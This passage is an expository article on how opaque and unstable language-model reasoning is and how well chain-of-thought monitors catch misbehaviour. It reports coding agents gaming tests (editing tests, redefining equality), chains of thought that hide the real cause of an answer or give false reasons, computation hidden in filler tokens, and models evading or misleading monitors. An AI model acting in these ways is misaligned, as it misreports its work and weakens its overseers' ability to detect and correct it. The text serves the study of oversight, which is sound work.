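# Opacity and Discontinuity in AI Reasoning: Effects on Predictability and Alignment

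## What is meant by an AI's thought patterns

A thought pattern is a recurring computation inside an AI system that influences what the system does. Researchers mostly apply the idea to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many use the term "cognitive pattern" instead. Someone who knew a model's thought patterns could predict how it would act in untested situations. This knowledge is hard to get because models are opaque, meaning that nobody has a description of their reasoning that is both readable and accurate enough to predict their behavior. Models are also discontinuous, meaning that a small change in the situation, or a new version of the model, can greatly change how the model reasons or behaves.

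This matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, because calling a model aligned is largely a claim about how it will act in situations nobody has tested. If people can't read the model's reasoning or rely on its behaviour to stay consistent, they have little evidence for that claim beyond the tests they have already run.

### Inside a language model

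A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple connected units, called neurons, arranged in layers. *What is an LLM?*, an undated blog post, explains this layout with a toy network that reads only two letters at a time. Each input neuron responds to one letter in one position, so the neuron for "a" in first place responds to "an" and "ab" but not to "na". It then passes a signal to every neuron in the next layer. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input.

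Real models have many layers and process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one forward pass, the network takes in the tokens of the text so far, each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

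The first stage of training is pretraining, in which developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to improve the predictions. This teaches the network more than word statistics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the network needs something equivalent to long multiplication. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers helpfully.

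Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without giving it example answers to copy. The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and the training procedure strengthens the connections that led to a pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes one such setup, with four open models, 1,461 programming problems and 500 training steps. The models were rewarded for passing the tests, regardless of how they did so, and for putting their reasoning in the required format. The researchers kept a stricter checker out of the reward and used it only for auditing, because they wanted to find out whether this kind of training encourages models to exploit the tests.

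Many models write a chain of thought (CoT), text the model produces for itself before it answers or acts. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, attributes this to reinforcement learning, because models solved more puzzles when they wrote some things down partway through. Each token of the CoT becomes input for the next forward pass, so the text is part of the computation. But much of the computation within each pass is never put into words, and Bau thinks the CoT is worth looking at but is "not the full story".

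### A computation that influences action

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) takes its definition of a cognitive pattern from the behavioural selection model, an account of how training shapes AI motivations. The model defines a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions", and particular contexts can activate it. The standard example is a robot with a rule that says, roughly, to run the grabbing routine if the trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field. A pattern has a lot of influence if the robot would probably have acted differently without it.

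Betley gives a practical reason for talking about thought patterns. He argues that good science often needs the right concepts first and that the current vocabulary for language models is probably not the right one, so he proposes that researchers try terms closer to what training does to a network. The definition doesn't specify how large a thought pattern is. The trash rule is close to a reflex, while Marks and colleagues use the same phrase for logical reasoning, common-sense physics and even a whole persona, a character whose beliefs and manner the network has learned to simulate. A thought pattern can be anything in that range, provided it recurs and affects what the model does.

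Using the term "thought pattern" requires no assumption about consciousness, but the word "thought" still calls for some caution. IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026) reports that Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, had peer-reviewed hundreds of papers and found that 57% started from the assumption that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that they exist. He then built a neural network inside the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, with goats as the bits, and described it in the same human-like terms, which made the goats appear to cooperate. In the computational sense, the goat network also has thought patterns if some recurring computation in it affects the output, so the term can be used without assuming human-like traits. Words like "belief" and "goal" have stronger human connotations.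 Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute them to the network itself, but sensible to attribute them to the assistant character whose dialogue the network generates.

### One event at three levels

In a hypothetical example, a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make a failing test pass. The test passes only if a function returns a delivery date of 14 March, but a bug makes the function return 13 March. The agent changes the date in the test to 13 March, runs the test and reports success.

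The text is the most accessible level. Suppose the agent's CoT reads, "The expected value looks out of date, so I'll update it." This is easy to understand, but it is consistent with two explanations of the edit. It might accurately report what led to the edit, or the edit might have come from a computation that picks the shortest route to passing the test, with the remark about an outdated value added because it sounds plausible.

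The level below the text consists of activations, the numbers in each layer during the forward passes that produced those words and that edit. Bau reduces the study of this level to two questions, what information the activations contain and what the network uses it for. The network may not use all the information that is present. For example, the activations could contain the fact that the function has a bug without that fact affecting the choice to edit the test.

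The third level is the disposition, the tendency to act a certain way under given conditions. Researchers express it as a rate. For example, the agent might edit the test in 30 of 100 runs when the programmer asks only that the test pass, and in 2 of 100 when the programmer adds that the test is correct. A single transcript can't show these rates. A thought pattern is a computation, so it belongs to the level of activations, but people usually infer it from the text and the rates because those are easier to get.

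Real agents behave like this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues the ways coding agents game their rewards, including changing tests, fixtures or expected outputs. To measure how often this happens, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that an honest solution fails and every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects and on 2.9% of a comparable set of short algorithmic problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 divided their cheating among four techniques, including redefining the equality operator so that every comparison came out true.

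A rate therefore means little without its conditions. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the expected answers straight into its program on 0.7% of 145 well-posed problems, but on four of nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers. Nine problems is a very small sample, though the rate also rose for agents from two other companies. The same experiments show why a disposition doesn't identify the thought pattern behind it. Deleting the testing script looks like cheating, but Google's Gemini agent sometimes did it after producing a correct solution, and Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own files.

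### Opacity and discontinuity

A model's reasoning is opaque when no description of it is both readable by people and accurate enough to base predictions on. Each level of the example meets part of that requirement. The text is readable but may be wrong. The activations are complete but far too numerous to read. Bau contrasts neuroscientists, who can spend five years on a handful of neurons, with computer scientists, who can look at billions of signals within minutes but then struggle to make sense of them. A table of rates is readable and accurate for the conditions somebody measured, but it contains no reasoning that would carry over to other conditions. These limits don't make opacity permanent. Marks and colleagues think a good part of an assistant's behaviour follows from the traits of a human-like character, which is a more hopeful view than the one they mention of AI systems as alien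 creatures with inscrutable patterns of thought.

Discontinuity is a large change in how a model reasons or behaves after a small change in context, or between two versions of the model. Zhong and colleagues observed the first kind when they varied the instructions on their impossible problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and report any flawed test, so some of the drop came from the model following that instruction. But a milder prompt, which asked for a program "according to the provided specification" and forbade changes to the tests, left the rate above 85%. The size of the change also depended on the model and the task. o3's rate fell only to 33%, and on the larger software tasks a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

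A new version of a model can behave differently in areas far from anything its developers worked on. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the new version also expressed a desire to harm humans.

Not every difference in behaviour is a discontinuity. If the agent edits the test on Monday and fixes the bug on Tuesday, with the same model and the same instructions, the likely cause is the element of chance in picking tokens. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a model's errors along these lines with a standard formula from statistics:

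Error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that recurs in the same way on every attempt, and variance is the scatter between attempts. A discontinuity is a shift in the underlying rate of a behavior, so detecting one takes repeated runs. An agent that edits the test 30% of the time will go five runs in a row without doing so about one time in six, even if its disposition hasn't changed. Hägele and colleagues found that variance accounts for a growing share of errors as models reason for longer, which makes shifts harder to detect on long tasks.

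Discontinuity also differs from the sudden gains in capability that sometimes appear when developers build a larger model. An agent that edits the test may be able to fix the bug, but which of the two it does changes with the context. The prompts in *ImpossibleBench* separate this change in behavior from a change in capability, because they made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores on the original, solvable problems.

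### When a description is good enough

A predictive summary is a short description of how a model reasons. It is good to the extent that a reader who has only the summary can predict what the model will do on new inputs. For the coding agent, "The agent cares about passing tests" is a poor summary because it fits nearly everything the agent might do. "The agent edits a test when it can write to the file and the instructions mention only passing" is better because it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. The summary also has to be short enough to read, which rules out a full copy of the weights, even though the weights would predict the model's behaviour very well.

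A closely related idea in the research literature is simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In forward simulation, the observer uses the explanation to predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees one answer with its explanation, then predicts the answer to an altered input. The observer can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both.

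Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual version into a score. A model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first will conclude about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

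Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or a third. Mayne and colleagues measured gains between 11% and 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. The observer in this design knows the model's answer to a very similar case, so the task is easier than predicting from a description alone.

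*Would this change your answer? (2026)* applied the counterfactual test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five observer models. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models produced confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These results are compatible with the more positive one above, because yes-or-no judgements about patients and incomes depend on a few listed features that an explanation can name, while odd behaviour in open conversation has no such list.

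Some explanations were misleading even on the easier material. For most of the models for which Mayne and colleagues reported separate results, between 6% and 9% of explanations led every observer to a false prediction. For the smallest model, 15% did. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

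## Reasoning that the written text leaves out

GPT-5.2's principle about staying on course was an explanation for a reader. A chain of thought is more likely to be a record of how a model reached its answer, because the model writes it before the answer and then uses it as input. Faithfulness is the degree to which that text reports what determined the answer. The text can be unfaithful by omitting a cause or by giving a false one, and either way a reader will be wrong about what the model would do if the real cause changed.

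### Planted hints

Researchers cannot look up what determined a model's answer, so they introduce a known cause and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, see that the model picks A, and ask again with a hint that points to C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The faithfulness score is the share of hint-driven answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

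In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two models, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints. This is worse for a reader than a plain omission, because it gives a specific wrong reason for the answer.

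The low scores have a milder interpretation. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued at the ACL conference in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. A model might check option C first because of the hint, then write a sound argument for C. Exame reports that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. So the 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was unrelated to its answers. But leaving out the hint still makes the answers harder to predict, because a reader who sees only a sound argument for C has no reason to expect a different answer without the hint.

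The basic test has another weakness. Models pick tokens partly by chance, so a model might have switched to C without any hint. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, handles this by comparing many runs with and without the hint. Suppose a model picks C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 40 of the 60, although nobody can tell which 40. A second model, called the monitor, reads runs from both groups and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The researchers tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even when it didn't, so the monitor can tell the groups apart only by what the first model wrote.

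OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. In one set of health questions, the planted material was a patient's opinion, and it shifted Astra's answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes chains of thought that gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion, which made its influence hard to detect. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on this point they were more informative than the chains of thought.

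### Computation without words

A model doesn't need much reasoning to use a hint. Cases where a model does substantial reasoning without writing any of it down are harder to explain away. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) looked for such cases using filler tokens, which are fixed sequences such as a list of animal names or the digits of pi. They told 13 models to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and inserted the filler just before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any particular problem.

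Filler could help because every token passes through every layer of the network, and later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones. Each extra token therefore lets the network do more computation, even if the token is meaningless. The researchers used three tasks with 1,000 problems each: multiplying four-digit numbers, working out nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a snippet of code. Many of the models did better with filler, by up to 13 percentage points.

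The gains varied by model, task and kind of filler. For one open model, Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables, none helped with nested arithmetic, and only some helped with multiplication. Random numbers and the digits of pi made its multiplication worse when the prompt contained no worked examples, but improved it when the prompt contained ten. Lists of words reduced a larger model's accuracy at multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, mostly because the model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote long outputs instead of following the short answer format.

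Baherwani and colleagues studied how filler affected Qwen3-235B's activations while it counted variables, a task on which animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. Copying activations from about the first 30 of the model's 94 layers in a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference between the two. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the activations over the filler. From layer 15 onwards, it did better with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. This is evidence that information about the answer builds up while the model processes meaningless text, although the presence of information in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

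But extra computation can't be the whole explanation. On multiplication without worked examples, filler tokens still helped when the researchers stopped them from using information from the question. The tokens couldn't have done any computation specific to the problem, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the network distributes its attention.

The result most relevant to oversight is that Claude Opus 4.5, with filler, met a hidden condition from modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders) without losing accuracy on the task it was openly doing. Someone reading the output would have seen filler and a correct answer. Baherwani and colleagues showed this in artificial settings and don't claim that filler would get a model past a monitor in realistic misbehaviour. They also tried to strengthen the effect by training, but failed. Reinforcement learning made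 Qwen3-235B strongly favour some fillers over others, but produced no benefit that lasted into later tests.

### Why hard problems still need writing

All of this work is small compared with what reasoning models do when they can write. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several organisations, Korbak, Balesni and Mikulik (2025) call models that think in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because people can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They rely partly on what is often called the necessity argument, which holds that a model may leave easy reasoning unwritten but must write out its working when a problem is hard enough.

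A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take in one forward pass. A long calculation needs more steps than that. The model gets around the limit by writing an intermediate result, which then enters the first layer as input and can go through all the layers again. Filler text lets the network do more computation in parallel, but it can't carry a result back to the first layer because it is the same whatever the network has worked out.

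In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak describes this as good luck. He recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected capable agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors that nobody could read, which would have left only the agents' behaviour to supervise.

The necessity argument is compatible with the hint experiments, because following a hint takes hardly any steps. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary text about something else, which supports the argument. So when a model can't solve a problem in a few forward passes, some of its reasoning has to appear in the text, provided the model still writes in language that people can follow.

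But the argument covers only the reasoning a task requires, which may not include what a reader most wants to know. On a large project, the coding agent that edited the test might need to write down which file holds the test and what the function returns. It doesn't need to write that the edit is a shortcut, because saying so doesn't help it make the edit. A reader could see every necessary step and still not know whether the agent would fix the bug if the test file were locked.

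The argument also has no fixed threshold for "hard". If a new model can do in one pass a task that its predecessor had to write out, its reasoning on that task need not appear in the text. How far the threshold has moved has to be measured.

### Measuring what a monitor can find

Because faithfulness is so hard to establish, Guan and colleagues propose measuring monitorability, which is more practical. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. It depends on both the model and the monitor. If a model writes its reasoning truthfully in French and the monitor can't read French, the model is unmonitorable for that monitor. A text can also be useful without being a complete account of the model's reasoning, as long as it contains the evidence of cheating.

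To test monitorability, researchers need cases where they already know something about how the model reached its answer. The hint experiment provides one kind. A second kind is a problem with only a few possible solution paths, such as a math problem that requires a particular theorem, where researchers check whether the monitor can find that path in the text. A third kind is an outcome that shows what the model must have done, such as a pass on an impossible coding task, where researchers check whether the monitor can find evidence of the cheating.

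The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 bad runs and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run clears no good ones, so it scores 0. A coin toss scores 0.25.

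Multiplying the rates allows comparison between models that misbehave at different frequencies. F1, a common alternative, combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends heavily on how rare bad runs are. The monitor in the example gets an F1 of 0.84 with 100 good runs and 100 bad ones. With 10,000 good runs and the same 100 bad ones, its F1 drops to 0.14 because false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Its g-mean² is 0.72 in both cases. A model that misbehaved less often would look less monitorable by F1 even if its text were equally revealing. However, g-mean² hides the practical problem of the 1,000 false alarms in the larger sample, which somebody would have to check.

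With this score, Guan and colleagues compared monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Monitors with only the chain of thought did much better than monitors with only the actions, and longer chains of thought were generally more monitorable. They found that, on average, reinforcement learning didn't materially lower monitorability at the scale of the best models of the time. But on some tasks that a model could do with little reasoning, the text became shorter during training and monitorability fell. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's April 2026 release of the code for the score and most of the test data.

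More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only a record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. These percentages are limited evidence, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of records behind them or explained the change. AISI points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots. A convincing rationale next to a bad action might also have misled the monitor, as the false arguments in the hint experiments could mislead a person.

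### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In the tests of ordinary behaviour, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most text lengths. Most of the gap comes from how little Astra writes. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought are shorter, that they often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and that more of them are empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, but it remained in the questions that included a patient's opinion and in a set of tests about destructive actions.

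Wording also affected what the monitor caught. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described a similar workaround as ordinary code modularisation. Astra's wording was more ambiguous, and the monitor missed more of its workarounds, though OpenAI doesn't regard the wording as necessarily deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra hid things less skillfully. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra hid them in a more conspicuous place. There was no sign that it was less inclined to hide them. Monitors with access to everything, which OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

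Monitorability scores depend on the monitor and the test, so researchers also track two properties of the model itself. One is CoT controllability, which is how often a model successfully changes its written reasoning when instructed to. High controllability is a concern for monitoring because a model that can change its written reasoning on request might also be able to change it for other reasons. CoT-Control measures this property with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain relevant words.

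In March 2026 OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, with success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noted in the text that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it. OpenAI considered the low success rates good news. Six months later, OpenAI reported that in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Comparing texts of similar length matters because longer texts are harder to control. Astra's increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction. AISI ran its own version of the test and measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

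For example, OpenAI asked the models a trivia question about an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 reasoned at length about the instruction, then worked on the question anyway. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This doesn't contradict the necessity argument, because recalling a name takes few steps, but it shows that a chain of thought can have no connection to the answer that follows it.

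The other property is no-CoT capability, what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Researchers express it as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In the results that OpenAI published with Astra, AISI estimated the model's no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, since the problems or their solutions could have been in its training data. If so, the figure would partly reflect memory rather than reasoning.

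*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), an independent analysis, reached a broadly similar answer by a rougher method, using 37 benchmarks from several fields. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and a time horizon is hard to fit without tasks that the model fails. The raw calculation on short-answer tasks gave 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate dropped to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks with almost no variation gave 9 minutes. Their final estimate was 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

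Those adjustments involve tasks that nobody ran, so the analysis is better evidence for a large increase than for any particular number. The ability is also uneven. Without visible reasoning, Astra scored 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, and followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles. The horizon at which it succeeds 80% of the time, a better guide to what it can do dependably, was only about a minute and a half even on the adjusted figures. Filler also helped in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, where 500 counting tokens added about 12 points to Astra's score on competition mathematics, though shorter runs of filler lowered its score on one set of strategic questions by 10 points or more.

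Both properties are distinct from evading a monitor, which AISI didn't test. AISI also makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. OpenAI did test evasion, and found that Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when told to, and that it sometimes wrote less after merely learning that a monitor was present.

### The dispute over causes

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes the awkward fact that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report losses of this kind. OpenAI did report the loss, but people have disagreed since Astra's release about what caused it.

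In the system card, OpenAI discusses why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that no significant part of training graded the chain of thought directly, which matters because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning can learn to produce it. It is quite confident that architecture changes don't account for the rise. It also notes that controllability rose together with the model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. This is roughly what one would expect if both follow from a more capable model, since a model that can find the answer without writing out its reasoning can write anything in the chain of thought.

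But general capability is a vague explanation, and the jump was larger than the general trend suggested. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes from a group that had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that no-CoT horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimates are even roughly right, Astra got there years early, so something must have changed faster than before.

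#### Better prediction in the base model

One candidate is the quality of the base model, the network after pretraining. Developers measure this by perplexity, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token in text it hasn't seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Companies usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce important results in mathematics.

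A network has to do the calculations it learns in pretraining inside the forward pass, so a network that gets better at prediction has probably also got better at reasoning without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with how capable the finished models built on them are without a chain of thought.

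The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 10 November 2026), which examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-written data. It finds that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

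Perplexity can also explain when the leap in unwritten reasoning happened, which general capability can't easily do. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more useful. Those gains came largely from later stages of training. Perplexity began improving quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the leap came soon after.

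The same blogger cautions that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that scores depend on the data and on how a company divides text into tokens, which makes them hard to compare across companies. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so a correlation across a few generations can't show that perplexity alone is responsible.

#### Running the same layers again

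Architecture is the most disputed possible cause of reasoning that the text leaves out. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through each layer once. With recurrent depth, also called looping, the network sends its activations through some of the layers several times before it produces the next token. For example, a 60-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers three times gives each token 100 layers' worth of computation without adding any weights.

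The necessity argument depends on a limit to the number of steps in a forward pass, and looping raises that limit. Because the additional steps happen in activations, the model has less need to write down intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, and the decision to use looping clearly could affect it.

Press reports say that Astra uses looping, and draganover argues that the technique can increase no-CoT capability beyond what perplexity alone would give. OpenAI reportedly says that Astra uses only a little of it and that the harm to monitorability has been minimal. The November study doesn't quite settle the matter, because Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. That finding is consistent with the system card, whose firm denial concerned controllability.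 A design change could have helped Astra reason without writing while having no direct effect on how well it follows instructions about what it writes. Outsiders can't tell how much of the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes came from looping without comparing versions of the model with and without it.

#### Reinforcement learning and model-written data

Perplexity and architecture help explain why Astra needs its text less, but they don't explain as directly why it has more control over the text. OpenAI's findings on that control are mixed. In its March 2026 work on CoT-Control, OpenAI found that more training with verifiable rewards lowered controllability, which was reassuring because developers were increasingly using that kind of training. But OpenAI then saw Astra's controllability rise during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported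 that both reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase controllability.

Length may explain part of the March result. If training makes a model write more, and longer texts are harder to control, the success rate will fall even if the model's control over a text of any given length stays the same. Length can't explain the rise in Astra, because OpenAI compared texts of similar length.

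A more likely explanation for the differing findings is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Training with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever leads to correct answers. A model that needs its chain of thought to answer correctly will tend to drop an instruction that interferes with it, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, and training will reinforce that. A model that can reach the answer without the written reasoning can follow the instruction without losing accuracy. This is a conjecture, but it fits OpenAI's observation that controllability and no-CoT capability rose together. If it is right, the March finding was true of weaker base models but stopped being reliable once the base models improved.

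The role of model-written data is less clear. Developers increasingly train new models on text from older ones, and this text can include finished chains of thought. A model trained on them might treat reasoning as another style of writing that it can imitate or alter. If so, a company could increase controllability through its choice of training data, even if it never grades a chain of thought.

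Pachocki and colleagues call no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can reshape its reasoning may rarely do so, and Inc. Russia's account of the study says that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past a monitor.

Besides the technical causes, cost gives developers a reason to have models write out less of their reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power in total. A company that serves millions of requests therefore has a reason to prefer the larger model. Developers could reverse decisions about looping, training data or text length if they were willing to pay for it, but giving up lower perplexity would be much harder because better prediction is the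 main purpose of pretraining.

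## Written reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

Hard problems may force a model to write out its working, but this helps a reader only if the model writes in language people can follow. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't require such language. A coding agent that repairs the delivery-date function earns the same reward whether it reasoned in full sentences, private shorthand or nonsense. During training, a model's written language can move away from ordinary human usage, a change called language drift.

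Korbak and colleagues explain why reasoning models made this a bigger concern. Earlier models were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, which favoured ordinary language. Rewards for correct answers do not favour it. Much as with activations, they affect the chain of thought only through what it contributes to the answer. The text mostly stays readable because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

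Other pressures also shape the wording, such as the penalties some developers put on long reasoning. Even training that grades only the final output can make the reasoning look safer without making it more accurate, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, since later tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

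### From shorthand to nonsense

The mildest form of drift is jargon. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

The shorthand that makes a model's reasoning harder to read may still come from people. The essay *the unintelligibility is ours* looks at how DeepSeek V3.2 solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces, abbreviated the animals' names and occasionally used a Chinese word. The abbreviations didn't save tokens, so they are poor evidence that DeepSeek's penalty on long reasoning had begun to produce a compressed private language. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and putting the full words back into a 92-token passage shortened it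 to 89. One of the Chinese phrases contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake among people who type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned both the mistake and the shorthand from human notes.

Mixing languages was one of the first signs of drift in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early 2025 model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, switched between English and Chinese and was often hard to read. Sullivan and Koller doubt that this always counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch languages. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes later figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which used non-Latin script for 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, though they were more common when the model was stuck in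 a repetitive loop.

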